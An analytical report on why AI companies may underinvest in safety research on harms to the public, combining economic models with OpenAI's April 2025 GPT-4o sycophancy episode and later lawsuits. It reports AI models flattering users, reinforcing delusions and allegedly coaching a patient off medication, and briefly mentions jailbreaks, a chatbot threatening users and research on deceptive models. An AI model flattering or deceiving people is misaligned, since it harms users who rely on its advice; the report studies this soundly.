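# Why AI Companies May Underinvest in Safety Research on Public Risks

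## The claim and the terms it uses

Companies that develop general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, do much of the research on making those models safe, and they pay for it out of commercial budgets. Critics argue that these companies therefore study the failures their customers notice, because those failures cost them money, and spend too little on risks that fall mainly on the public: damage to democracy, violations of human rights, and catastrophe. The claim adapts an old argument in economics about pollution and scientific research. In this report, "firm" means a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

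### What safety research consists of

A general-purpose model is a large network of numerical values, called weights, which training adjusts until the network produces useful text, images or computer code. Developers do not program its behavior line by line and cannot always predict what it will do. Much of the safety research inside firms therefore deals with steering a model's behavior, studying its internal workings, finding inputs that make it fail, and measuring the harm it could help someone do.

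Steering mostly means preference training, which pushes a model towards answers that people, or models standing in for them, rate highly. In a simple version, the model writes two answers to the same question, a rater picks the better one, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form. It works poorly when raters cannot judge the answers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a review of work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describes an experiment on this problem in which a weak language model evaluated a far more capable one, to simulate a future where people must supervise systems that outperform them.

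Interpretability researchers try to turn a model's weights into something a person can understand. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic located patterns inside a medium-sized language model that correspond to concepts such as unsafe code, bias and deception. Strengthening or weakening a pattern changed the model's behavior. They said this showed only that the method might plausibly become useful for safety.

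Robustness work concerns how a model handles inputs unlike its training data, including inputs designed to make it fail. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found in 2024 that rewriting a harmful request in the past tense could get a model to answer it despite training to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites this result. One response is adversarial training, in which researchers create such trick inputs and train the model on them.

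Dangerous-capability testing means checking whether a model could, for example, help a user design a biological weapon or evade human oversight by copying its weights to a new server. Many firms tie these tests to a safety framework, a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities the firm tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

Each of the four examples can be either safety research or safety practice. Safety research produces new knowledge about how to find or reduce harm from AI systems. Safety practice uses existing safety knowledge to build, test and run a system. Running an established bioweapons test on next month's model is practice, while investigating whether models act differently once they recognize a test is research. The distinction matters because practice mainly improves the firm's own product, whereas the knowledge research produces can spread to competitors,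 regulators and the public. A firm might therefore apply existing safety knowledge carefully but add very little to it.

Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary between research that makes a model safer and research that makes it more capable. They count as safety research only technical work against large-scale misuse and accidents that is done while a system is under development. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an agenda drawn up by an international group of scientists, has a wider scope: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening after release. The definition of safety research above covers all three areas.

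### Who bears the risk and who gets the return

Suppose a travel agency's website chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about canceling a booking. The agency's reputation suffers, so it has reason to pay its AI supplier for a safer model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses this case to illustrate how commercial demand for safety can pass up the supply chain. Now suppose someone uses an image generator to make a fake sexual picture of a neighbor. The neighbor is not a customer of any company involved, so they can't press for a safer model by canceling a subscription.

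The neighbor's injury is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the transaction. A public-interest risk is one whose harm falls largely on people other than the firm and its customers, though a cyberattack or a flood of false information can hurt paying customers too. Some of these risks are catastrophic, meaning they threaten mass death, vast economic loss or lasting loss of human control. The categories overlap. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio names three new kinds of catastrophic risk: destruction by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to AI systems. His earlier essay for the Journal of Democracy also treated concentrated power as a threat to democracy.

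The private return on a piece of safety research is what it brings the firm that pays for it, whether in sales, avoided lawsuits, easier hiring or a better model. The social return is what the same research brings everyone, including the firm. The two can differ greatly, as they do for a good test of what models can do. One group's use of the test does not stop another group from using it, and regulators, business customers and the public all gain from the results. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a paper on the economics of such tests, the private return is therefore only a fraction of the social return.

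Underinvestment means spending below the level at which one more dollar of research would prevent one dollar of harm to society. A gap between the private and social returns does not by itself show underinvestment. Suppose a study costs $10 million, earns the firm $4 million and spares other people $50 million of harm. A firm that considers only its own return won't fund the study, and society loses. If the same study earned the firm $12 million, the firm would fund it regardless of how much others benefited. To show underinvestment, a critic therefore has to find research that is worthwhile for society but earns the firm too little to cover its cost.

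### Three complaints that people run together

Public criticism of firms' safety work mixes three charges: that firms do too little safety research, that they study the wrong risks, and that outsiders cannot rely on the findings or never see them. Any one of these could be true while the others are false.

The claim that AI companies do too little of this research is about quantity, so settling it would take figures for what they spend and some estimate of the harm that more spending would prevent. A small team or a low number of papers is weak evidence at best.

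The charge that companies study the wrong risks is about how they divide their safety research spending, whatever the total. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, sorted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities. Company research increasingly concentrates on training and testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, and the use of AI in medicine and finance. The share was only 6% at universities, which do not sell chatbots, so commercial motives can't be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues also point to academics' lack of access to the usage logs and incident reports that such research needs, which the companies hold.

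It is also unclear whether firms' safety reports can be trusted. Delaney and colleagues observe that a firm may prefer to develop its own safety tests, and might design tests that look rigorous but are fairly easy to pass. Hiring outside testers helps only partly, since they may learn that lenient testers get more work. Safety research can also increase a firm's legal risk, because a court may be more likely to find the firm negligent after an accident if its own experiments had shown that its products might be unsafe.

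Companies can also have respectable reasons for not publishing safety research. Publishing a defense against misuse can show attackers how to defeat it, a safety result may help competitors build better products, and sometimes nobody wants to write the paper. Unpublished work makes the other two charges harder to judge, because counting papers misses it.

The economic argument applies most directly to how much firms spend on public-interest risks and what they choose to study. It explains unreliable or missing findings only if we also assume that a firm can lose money by learning something or letting others learn it.

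### Why firms do safety research at all

Delaney and colleagues identify three commercial reasons for companies to do safety research. First, a reputation for safety attracts customers and skilled staff, while a public failure does damage, as it did to Microsoft when "Sydney", an alter ego of its Bing chatbot, threatened users. Second, a firm may need research results to comply with current regulations or prepare for expected ones, such as requirements that AI decisions be explainable. Third, some safety techniques also improve the product. The standard example is RLHF, which researchers first developed for safety and which turned out to make models much more helpful.

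These reasons favor some topics over others. All three apply to preference training, which reduces offensive replies, helps keep a model from giving answers that the law may prohibit, and pleases users. It was also the largest category among the papers that Delaney and colleagues counted.

Research on model organisms of misalignment is at the other end. These are small models that researchers deliberately build to show deception or some other dangerous trait, so that they can study it much as biologists study disease in mice. A firm can have reason to avoid this work, because it may alarm the public, supply evidence for new regulation and expose the firm to liability, and it does little for the product. Firms also have little reputational incentive to study accidents that arise when several firms' AI systems interact, because it may be impossible to tell whose system was at fault. However,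 research that helps systems cooperate would have some commercial use.

### The argument in five premises

The case for underinvestment runs as follows.

1. Firms fund research according to its private return.
2. For research on public-interest risks, that return is below the social return.
3. Customer signals, staff incentives and competition widen the gap.
4. Company missions and values do not close it.
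5. The record of what firms study and do fits this account.

Therefore, outside incentives or outside research are needed.

The argument depends mainly on premises 1 and 2. If both hold, worthwhile research that earns a firm less than it costs will go undone unless someone else pays for it or changes what it earns. Premise 1 is a simplification, since founders and employees have convictions of their own, so the argument also needs premise 4. Delaney and colleagues note that a wish to reduce large-scale AI risks helped motivate the founding of all three firms they studied. They still left company values out of their analysis, because they could not tell how those values would affect the choice of research topics and because firms may become more profit-driven as the stakes grow. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) raises the same doubt more bluntly, stating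 that whatever these companies declare publicly, they are private firms with an incentive to beat competitors. At least one case fits premise 4 poorly, however. Researchers at Anthropic pioneered the work on model organisms, which is among the least commercially rewarding kinds of safety research.

Economic models disagree about Premise 3, or at least describe different kinds of competition. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn modeled firms racing to develop highly capable AI and found that competition may push them to favor speed over safety, according to the headline of a UChicago News article. Tsoy instead models businesses that buy access to an AI model and compete for customers. In his model, competition generally leads these businesses to invest more in safety than would maximize their industry's profit, while the firm that supplies the AI model may invest too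 little because it does not collect the full value of its effort. He limits this result to everyday errors, not catastrophic risks.

Premise 5 is the empirical one, and "fits" is a weak claim. We might see the same publication record if firms kept their best work private, or if the neglected topics were hard to study, as the similar figures for universities suggest. The conclusion also goes a little further than the premises. A shortfall in private research is a reason to look for remedies, but it does not guarantee that a liability rule or a public research program would do better.

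Premise 2, at least, is a mainstream view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the second edition of an assessment that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel. Its industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, though they did not necessarily endorse it. Under the heading "Market failures", Bengio and colleagues write that private actors have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their source". They add that many potential harms from AI, such as non-consensual intimate imagery, fall on third parties, so companies may lack sufficient reason to invest in research to reduce them. They also say that a firm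 that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one.

The passage is hedged throughout, and the report makes no policy recommendations, so it does not directly support the argument's conclusion. Bengio and colleagues support the sentence about diffuse and delayed harms by citing work on environmental policy, tobacco regulation and corporate short-termism in the financial crisis. This work is a respectable basis for expecting the same pattern in AI, though it does not measure what AI firms do.

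The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), explicitly drew the comparison with pollution and tobacco, but it also noted that a firm that releases risky models could lose its users' trust over the long term, which might push it towards safety more strongly than short-term competition pulls it away. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) extends this argument to whole industries. It says that a few high-profile incidents anywhere can damage public trust in a technology, so even rivals have reason to collaborate on some safety research. Both arguments carry weight for harms that people notice and can attribute to AI, but they are much weaker for harms that build up slowly or that nobody can trace to a particular system, which are the harms premise 2 is mostly about.

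## Why a firm gains less from safety research than society does

Premise 2 is that research on public-interest risks earns a firm less than the research is worth to society. A small model shows how this shortfall would change the firm's spending. The model's numbers are invented, so they don't indicate what any real firm spends or should spend.

### A model of safety spending

Suppose a harm has probability p0 if nobody does any research to prevent it. Spending r dollars on research lowers the probability to

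p(r) = p0·e^(−r/k)

where e is about 2.718 and k is a sum of money that measures how expensive it is to reduce the risk. Every k dollars cuts the remaining probability to about 37% of what it was. If k is $1 billion, then about $0.7 billion halves the risk and $2.3 billion cuts it to a tenth. Returns diminish: the first $2.3 billion takes a 10% risk down to 1%, while the next $2.3 billion takes it only from 1% to 0.1%.

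Now take a party that would lose X dollars if the harm occurred. Its expected cost is the research bill plus the loss multiplied by the probability of suffering it:

r + p0·e^(−r/k)·X

One more dollar of research adds a dollar to the first term and takes (p0·X/k)·e^(−r/k) off the second. The party should keep spending while that saving exceeds a dollar and stop when it equals a dollar. Setting the saving equal to 1 and solving for r gives

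r* = k·ln(p0·X/k)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If p0·X is less than k, even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, the formula gives a negative number, and the party spends nothing. A party that does spend stops when the remaining probability is k/X, so one with ten times as much to lose accepts only a tenth of the risk.

The formula is the same for a firm and for society except for the value of X, which differs because society's loss includes everyone's. Spending less than society's r* is underinvestment as defined earlier. In both illustrations below, k is $1 billion.

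| Illustration | Chance without research | Party | Loss if it happens | Research spending | Remaining chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophe | 1% | Firm | $1 trillion | $2.3 billion | 0.1% |
| 1. Catastrophe | 1% | Society | $10 trillion | $4.6 billion | 0.01% |
| 2. Diffuse political harm | 10% | Firm | $10 billion | Nothing | 10% |
| 2. Diffuse political harm | 10% | Society | $1 trillion | $4.6 billion | 0.1% |

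In the catastrophe example, the firm's expected loss without research is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. That is ten times k, and the logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so the firm spends $2.3 billion on research. Society's expected loss is a hundred times k, and the logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so the best amount for society is $4.6 billion. The firm bears a tenth of the harm and spends half of what would be best for society, but the remaining risk is ten times as high as it would be with the full amount. Society is left with an expected loss of $10 billion, which another $2.3 billion of research would have cut to $1 billion.

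The political harm might be a slow loss of trust in elections among millions of people, which would cost the firm little in lost sales or lawsuits. The firm's expected loss is 10 percent of $10 billion, or $1 billion, which equals k. The first dollar of research would therefore save the firm only a dollar, so it has no reason to start. Society faces an expected loss of $100 billion, which $4.6 billion of research would cut to $1 billion. On these figures, commercial incentives lead the firm to neglect the less dramatic harm more.

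### Why the firm's loss is smaller than society's

Externalities account for most of the difference between the two values of X. The firm counts strangers' losses only if a lawsuit, a fine or a boycott makes it pay for them, which is unlikely when the harm is as hard to trace as the one in Illustration 2.

Making the firm liable for everything would solve this only if the firm could pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that people and companies treat liability greater than their assets as if it equaled their assets. Someone with $30,000 will make the same choices whether they would owe $30,000 or $100,000 for an accident. Shavell's injurer, like the firm above, weighs the cost of taking care against the expected loss. Under strict liability, where injurers pay for any accident they cause, they take less care the fewer assets they have, and those with few enough take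 none.

This is one way to understand Illustration 1. A firm with assets of $1 trillion would spend $2.3 billion even if the courts held it liable for the full $10 trillion, because it can't lose more than its assets. In Illustration 2, by contrast, a firm rich enough to survive a $10 billion loss could pay much more if anyone had a claim against it. Bigger assets would therefore strengthen the incentive to prevent a catastrophe but do little about harms that nobody can trace.

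The type of liability matters too. Under a negligence rule, an injurer who takes due care owes nothing. Shavell found that this stronger incentive leads some injurers to take full care even though they couldn't pay for the whole accident. It would not be enough in Illustration 1, because full care would cost the firm $4.6 billion, whereas spending $2.3 billion and risking a ruinous judgment would cost it $3.3 billion in expectation.

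Shavell also distinguished how carefully to do something from whether to do it at all. His example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The firm in Illustration 1 could make the same mistake. Its expected cost is $3.3 billion, so it would go ahead with a system that earned it $5 billion. If that $5 billion were the system's whole benefit, nobody should build it, because the expected cost to society is $5.6 billion even with the research that society would want.

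A firm can also undervalue safety that benefits its own customers. In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, Spence (1975) studied a monopoly that chooses both the price and the quality of its product. He argued that the seller can't tell from prices how much quality is worth to inframarginal customers, who would buy even at a higher price. It learns mainly from marginal customers, who would stop buying if the price rose slightly.

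Suppose a hospital and a hobbyist pay the same monthly fee for an AI model. A safety improvement is worth $10 a month to the hospital and $1 to the hobbyist, who is close to canceling. The firm can raise the fee by only $1 without losing the hobbyist, so it collects $2 for an improvement worth $11. If the improvement costs $5 a month, the firm won't make it.

This effect doesn't always reduce safety. If the customers closest to leaving were the most worried about safety, the firm would provide more safety than its average customer wanted. The firm could also sell the hospital a separate, more expensive version. And Spence was writing about a monopoly, while general-purpose AI has several sellers. His argument is probably best taken as a reason to doubt that sales measure the value of safety, even to the people paying for it. A regulator would face a similar problem, because it would need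 to know how much customers value quality on average.

### Findings that rivals use free

A further problem is that other people can use the results of research. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) expected competitive markets to spend too little on producing knowledge because research is risky, inventors can keep only part of what their results are worth, and a finding needs to be produced only once, however many people use it.

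Arrow explained why knowledge is hard to sell. Buyers can't tell what a finding is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. Anyone who buys it can reproduce it cheaply. Employees take what they know to their next job, and using a discovery in a product usually reveals part of the discovery. Patents solve only part of this problem. In Arrow's example, tests show that a certain metal resists high heat. To reward the discoverer in full, the law would have to require payment from everyone who used the metal for its heat resistance and from every later researcher whom the result prompted to test related metals.

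Something similar could happen with safety research. Suppose a firm discovers that a common training method teaches models to hide their mistakes. Rivals can drop the method as soon as they hear of it, and researchers elsewhere can build on the result, without paying. The firm could keep the discovery secret and sell a more reliable product, but its rivals' models would go on hiding their mistakes. Arrow noticed that, in general, the more of a finding's value an inventor captures, the less everyone else uses the finding.

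He expected the shortfall to be greatest in basic research, whose results are used only in further research. Much research on how models work internally is of this kind. It may be years before anyone can use it to prevent an accident, and the firm that paid for it may not be the one that benefits.

In the model, firms can free-ride on each other's research. If several firms would each lose $1 trillion in the same catastrophe, and any firm's research protects them all, each wants total research spending to be $2.3 billion. Once one firm has spent that much and published the results, the others do best to spend nothing. Adding more firms increases their combined potential loss but leaves total spending at $2.3 billion.

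Arrow's argument, however, applies to all research, including research that makes AI more capable, so it cannot show on its own that safety gets too small a share of a firm's budget. That conclusion also requires an argument about externalities. A firm that improves its model's coding loses some of the value to imitators, but it can charge customers for the improvement until they copy it. A safety finding has few obvious buyers if it mostly protects people who aren't the firm's customers.

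### Safety as a public good

Economists call something a public good if using it leaves no less for others and nobody can prevent others from using it. A stable climate is the usual example. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues consider how far AI safety fits this description. They argue that markets may provide too little of it because each company pays for its own safety measures but captures only part of the benefit. Countries are similarly tempted to wait for someone else to pay.

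Only some of what goes into safety is public in this sense. Knowledge about how to make a system safe often is, although patents or secrecy can restrict a technique for a while. Computing power, research money and skilled staff are not. For example, a researcher working for one firm is unavailable to another. Overlap with capability research can also limit sharing. Blomquist and colleagues regard incident-response procedures and tools for detecting harmful content as fairly easy to separate from capability work. Research on aligning advanced systems, or on supervising them as they improve, is much harder to separate, so firms and governments may not want to share it.

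That weakens the case for calling such research a public good. But as with RLHF, the overlap gives a firm a commercial reason to fund it, so underinvestment should be greatest in research that protects outsiders and does little for the product.

How different parties' efforts combine also matters. The model adds up everyone's spending, which suits a problem that many groups can each help solve. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish this from problems where a single breakthrough could help everyone, such as a better method for proving mathematically that software behaves as intended. One party with enough to gain might pay for all of that research, whatever the others did. Other risks depend on the least careful developer, and extra research at the most careful firm won't reduce them much if the careless one ignores it.

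Blomquist and colleagues caution that calling safety everyone's responsibility can make it easier for the companies and governments creating the risk to avoid their own. They add that companies may invest less in safety if they must share their advances while still paying for them.

### How much society should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk*, Jones (2025), a Stanford economist, tried to estimate how much safety spending is worth to society. He used the same kind of risk curve as the model above but added a floor, because some risk may remain however much is spent. In his model, a representative person gives up some consumption over a period of years to reduce the chance of human extinction at the end of that period.

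His baseline assumes a 1% chance of extinction over ten years. Spending could eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. He values a life at $10 million, close to the figure American government agencies use, and gives no weight to future generations.

On these assumptions, Jones found that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. When he changed one assumption at a time, the figure ranged from 5.9%, if spending could eliminate only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5%, if people gave modest weight to future generations. He then ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random, including an extinction risk anywhere from 0 to 2%. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of runs. It was zero in a third of runs, typically because the risk was small or the spending ineffective. When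 he allowed for risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

These percentages look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per American. That spending would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. In the March 2025 draft, Jones appears to compare a single year's payment with the value of a whole remaining life, although people would pay for ten years. With all ten years counted, the baseline assumptions would justify no spending unless each dollar removed more than twice as much risk or people gave some weight to future generations.

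This problem doesn't affect Jones's simpler calculation. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person. Even entirely selfish people should therefore be willing to pay a great deal for measures that work. But it is hard to know how well they work. Halving the removable risk costs a whole year's GDP in Jones's baseline and $0.7 billion in the illustrations above, and neither figure comes from measurement. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones said he can't tell exactly what the right number is.

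The estimate also covers all spending to reduce the risk, not only research. It isn't evidence about what firms do, because the model has no firms, only a person deciding how to spend their own income. Jones discusses companies in his conclusion, where he writes that their actions involve "huge externalities" and that the result without intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

### Objections to the gap

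AI also has benefits that firms don't capture. If a model helps a scientist find a cheap new drug, patients may gain far more than the AI company earns. In support of this objection, Arrow found that an inventor who radically lowers production costs cannot collect the whole benefit, because buyers gain from lower prices. Jones notes from his earlier work that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. On this view, the benefits firms don't count could outweigh the harms they don't count, and firms might develop AI too slowly.

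The benefits of an AI system mostly bear on whether to build it, and how soon. Once a firm has decided to build it, the benefits are no reason to skip safety research that costs less than the harm it prevents, unless the research delays those benefits. Suppose each dollar the firm spends on safety costs society two dollars in total, because a useful product arrives later. Society's preferred spending in Illustration 1 then falls from $4.6 billion to $3.9 billion. It would fall to the firm's $2.3 billion only if each dollar of research cost society ten dollars. That's possible if the research causes a long delay to a very valuable product, but less likely if it can go on alongside development.

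A second objection is that a firm's owners and employees would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else, and none of them could enjoy the firm's profits after human extinction. This gives them a stake beyond the value of their shares, but a small one compared with everyone else's. If 10,000 owners, managers and employees each value their own life at $10 million, the firm's possible loss in Illustration 1 rises by $100 billion, and its spending rises from $2.3 billion to $2.4 billion. For that spending to come close to what society would want, the owners would have to care about other people's lives too. The objection is weaker still for political harm, since wealthy owners may feel little of it.

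A more serious version is that the real problem is ignorance. People who know that a technology could kill them have every reason to be careful, so perhaps careless people don't understand the danger. In the model, underestimating the risk leads to the same spending as an externality. A firm that would bear the entire $10 trillion loss but believes the chance is 0.1% when it is really 1% spends $2.3 billion, just like a firm that knows the true risk and bears a tenth of the loss. We therefore can't tell from budgets alone which is happening. The remedy would differ, though, because charging a firm for harm it doesn't expect may change little until someone shows it the risk. Finding out how large the risk is also takes research, and Arrow's reasons for expecting too little research apply to that work too.

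Finally, the amount of underinvestment depends on how effective the research is, as well as on the gap in incentives. When the firm and society would both spend something, the difference between their amounts is k times the logarithm of the ratio of society's loss to the firm's. In Illustration 1 that comes to $2.3 billion. If safety research were ten times as effective, so that k was $100 million, it would be only $230 million. If k were $10 billion, the firm would spend nothing and society would want $23 billion. If k were more than $100 billion, the research would cost more than the harm it prevented, so society wouldn't want to spend anything either. There would then be no underinvestment, even though the firm would still bear only a tenth of the loss.

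The model also leaves out competition over speed, which could make firms spend less than their own losses would justify. Even without this competition, premise 2 gives good reason to expect a shortfall when the research works well enough to be worth its cost, most of the harm would fall on outsiders, and the results do little to improve the product.

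## Customer satisfaction as a guide to safety work

According to premise 3, customer signals widen the gap between the private and social returns on safety research. A firm with hundreds of millions of users can't interview them all, so it measures which answers they rate highly, which version of the product they prefer and how much they use it. These measurements come only from people who use the product. The firm uses them to train the model, to help decide whether to release it and to choose which faults to fix.

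### How user feedback reaches the model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated the models in ChatGPT. Developers took a model already trained on a large body of text and trained it further on examples of ideal answers. They then used reinforcement learning, much as in RLHF, with reward signals for whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for model behavior), and whether users liked it. The weight on each signal affects what the model learns.

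An example with invented numbers shows how the weights can go wrong. Someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The main reward signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.4, while a new signal based on user ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the new signal gets 30% of the weight, the candid answer still wins, by 0.71 to 0.55. The developers then add another signal, also weighted at 30%, that happens to give the two answers the same scores as the user ratings did. Either signal would have looked harmless if added alone, but together they reduce the main signal's weight to 40%, and the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.62.

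The firm also considers user feedback when deciding whether to release the model. In an A/B test, a small group of users gets the new version while everyone else keeps the old one. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and "usage patterns", which it did not define. A common usage measure in software is retention, the share of users still using a product after a week or a month. Higher retention gives the firm a commercial reason to release the new version, whether users return for better advice or because they have come to depend on the praise.

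Ratings give a firm information that prices don't. The monopolist in Spence's model learns mainly from customers who are about to leave, but a loyal customer can press thumbs-down without canceling. Faults that annoy users therefore soon show up in the data, but a fault that pleases users raises the score, and a fault that hurts someone else may not show up.

OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a release. Such tests give outsiders some protection, but only from dangers that someone at the company has thought to test for. In April 2025 OpenAI's tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and for its most advanced models the company also checked for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Strauss and colleagues found that AI companies' occasional disclosures about risk also focused almost entirely on malicious use and ignored commercial uses that could do as much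 harm.

### Whose interest an answer serves

An answer can please the user now, serve the user's long-term interests, or benefit people outside the conversation. Ratings directly measure only the user's immediate satisfaction.

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents and it invents a court case. The lawyer may rate the answer highly because it looks like what the brief needed. But when the judge can't find the case, the lawyer will complain or switch to another product. The chatbot's developer therefore has a good commercial reason to study why models make things up, at least when users are likely to find out.

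Flattery is harder to detect. If a user gives a thumbs-up to a chatbot that calls their restaurant plan brilliant, and the restaurant fails two years later, the firm will have long since used that rating in training. The owner may also blame the rent rather than the advice. Ratings won't reveal this harm, but the firm could discover it by following users over time or asking experts to judge the advice.

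Suppose a political campaign buys thousands of messages from an AI company, each tailored to the fears of a particular voter. The messages mislead the voters, and the campaign wins. The campaign is satisfied on election day and years later, but the voters never had a way to rate the messages. Measuring the customer's satisfaction better, or over a longer period, would only help the company build a system that misleads voters more effectively.

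Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit drew a related distinction between direct and social alignment in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022). Direct alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals of whoever operates it. Social alignment takes account of everyone the system affects, including people who bear its externalities. They argued that direct alignment mainly requires better technical methods, and that social alignment also requires governance because a system may do exactly what its operator wants at other people's expense.

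The invented court case is a failure of direct alignment, and customers will pay to have it fixed. The campaign's messages are directly aligned but socially misaligned. Flattery is directly aligned if the user wants to hear something pleasant, but not if the user wants to open a restaurant that survives. Customer signals should therefore make firms good at direct alignment where users can judge the results for themselves.

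### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered or agreed with users at the expense of truth or their own interests. It also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent information, including an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also concluded that user ratings had probably amplified the problem, because they sometimes favor agreeable answers. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations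 made the effects worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy.

Before release, automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some employees who tried it by hand thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company also had research projects on emotional reliance and on mirroring, in which a model reflects a user's mood or views back at them, but it had not yet made that work part of its release process.

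OpenAI released the model because test users had responded well, even though a few people were uneasy about it. It later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), which removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

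OpenAI first explained the problem on April 29 in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities. In a longer account on May 2, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to testing by hand. It would also treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results were good. Some users could volunteer to try new versions early, and the company would publish known limitations with each update.

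Both accounts are OpenAI's own, and the company had reason to present the episode as an honest mistake. But it also admitted putting users' approval ahead of its own testers' doubts, which it had little reason to invent. The case is less clear evidence of too little research, because OpenAI was already studying a closely related problem. It lacked the safety practice of testing for sycophancy before a release.

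*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the two accounts, called the first one "paper thin." It also cited press reports that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some people's delusions for a while, so the April update had worsened an existing problem.

### Do dissatisfied users keep a firm honest?

Defenders of the firms can reply that dissatisfied users leave, and that OpenAI withdrew the update within days, far faster than a court or regulator could have acted. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, the company could not ignore a widespread complaint.

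This works when users notice a fault and dislike it. Yet the users in the A/B test had liked the same model. OpenAI didn't explain why the wider public reacted differently. The flattery may have seemed ridiculous once people could compare answers, or the larger group may have included more people who objected. Either way, the company learned about the problem only after everyone had the update.

Critics also continued to call GPT-4o overly agreeable after OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI removed it from the consumer app on February 13, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, had reportedly died the day before. Her parents allege that GPT-4o wrote a 25-day schedule for reducing her seizure medication to zero and praised her for refusing a blood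 test that could have revealed the reduction. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the model had since been discontinued. The allegations are unproven, but if they are true, Wan may well have looked like a satisfied customer in the company's data until she died.

Families have since sued over such harms. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. Tech Justice Law Project, which represents plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that they all claim GPT-4o is a defective product. In one of the best-known suits, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine say that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself. OpenAI denied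 causing his death and attributed it, in whole or in part, to his misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The families do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed in June 2026, and eight more states filed coordinated suits on October 14. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming its products were safe, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and dependence. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) reports that Oregon sued for at least $2 billion on November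 17, alleging that OpenAI deliberately designed such features to hook users.

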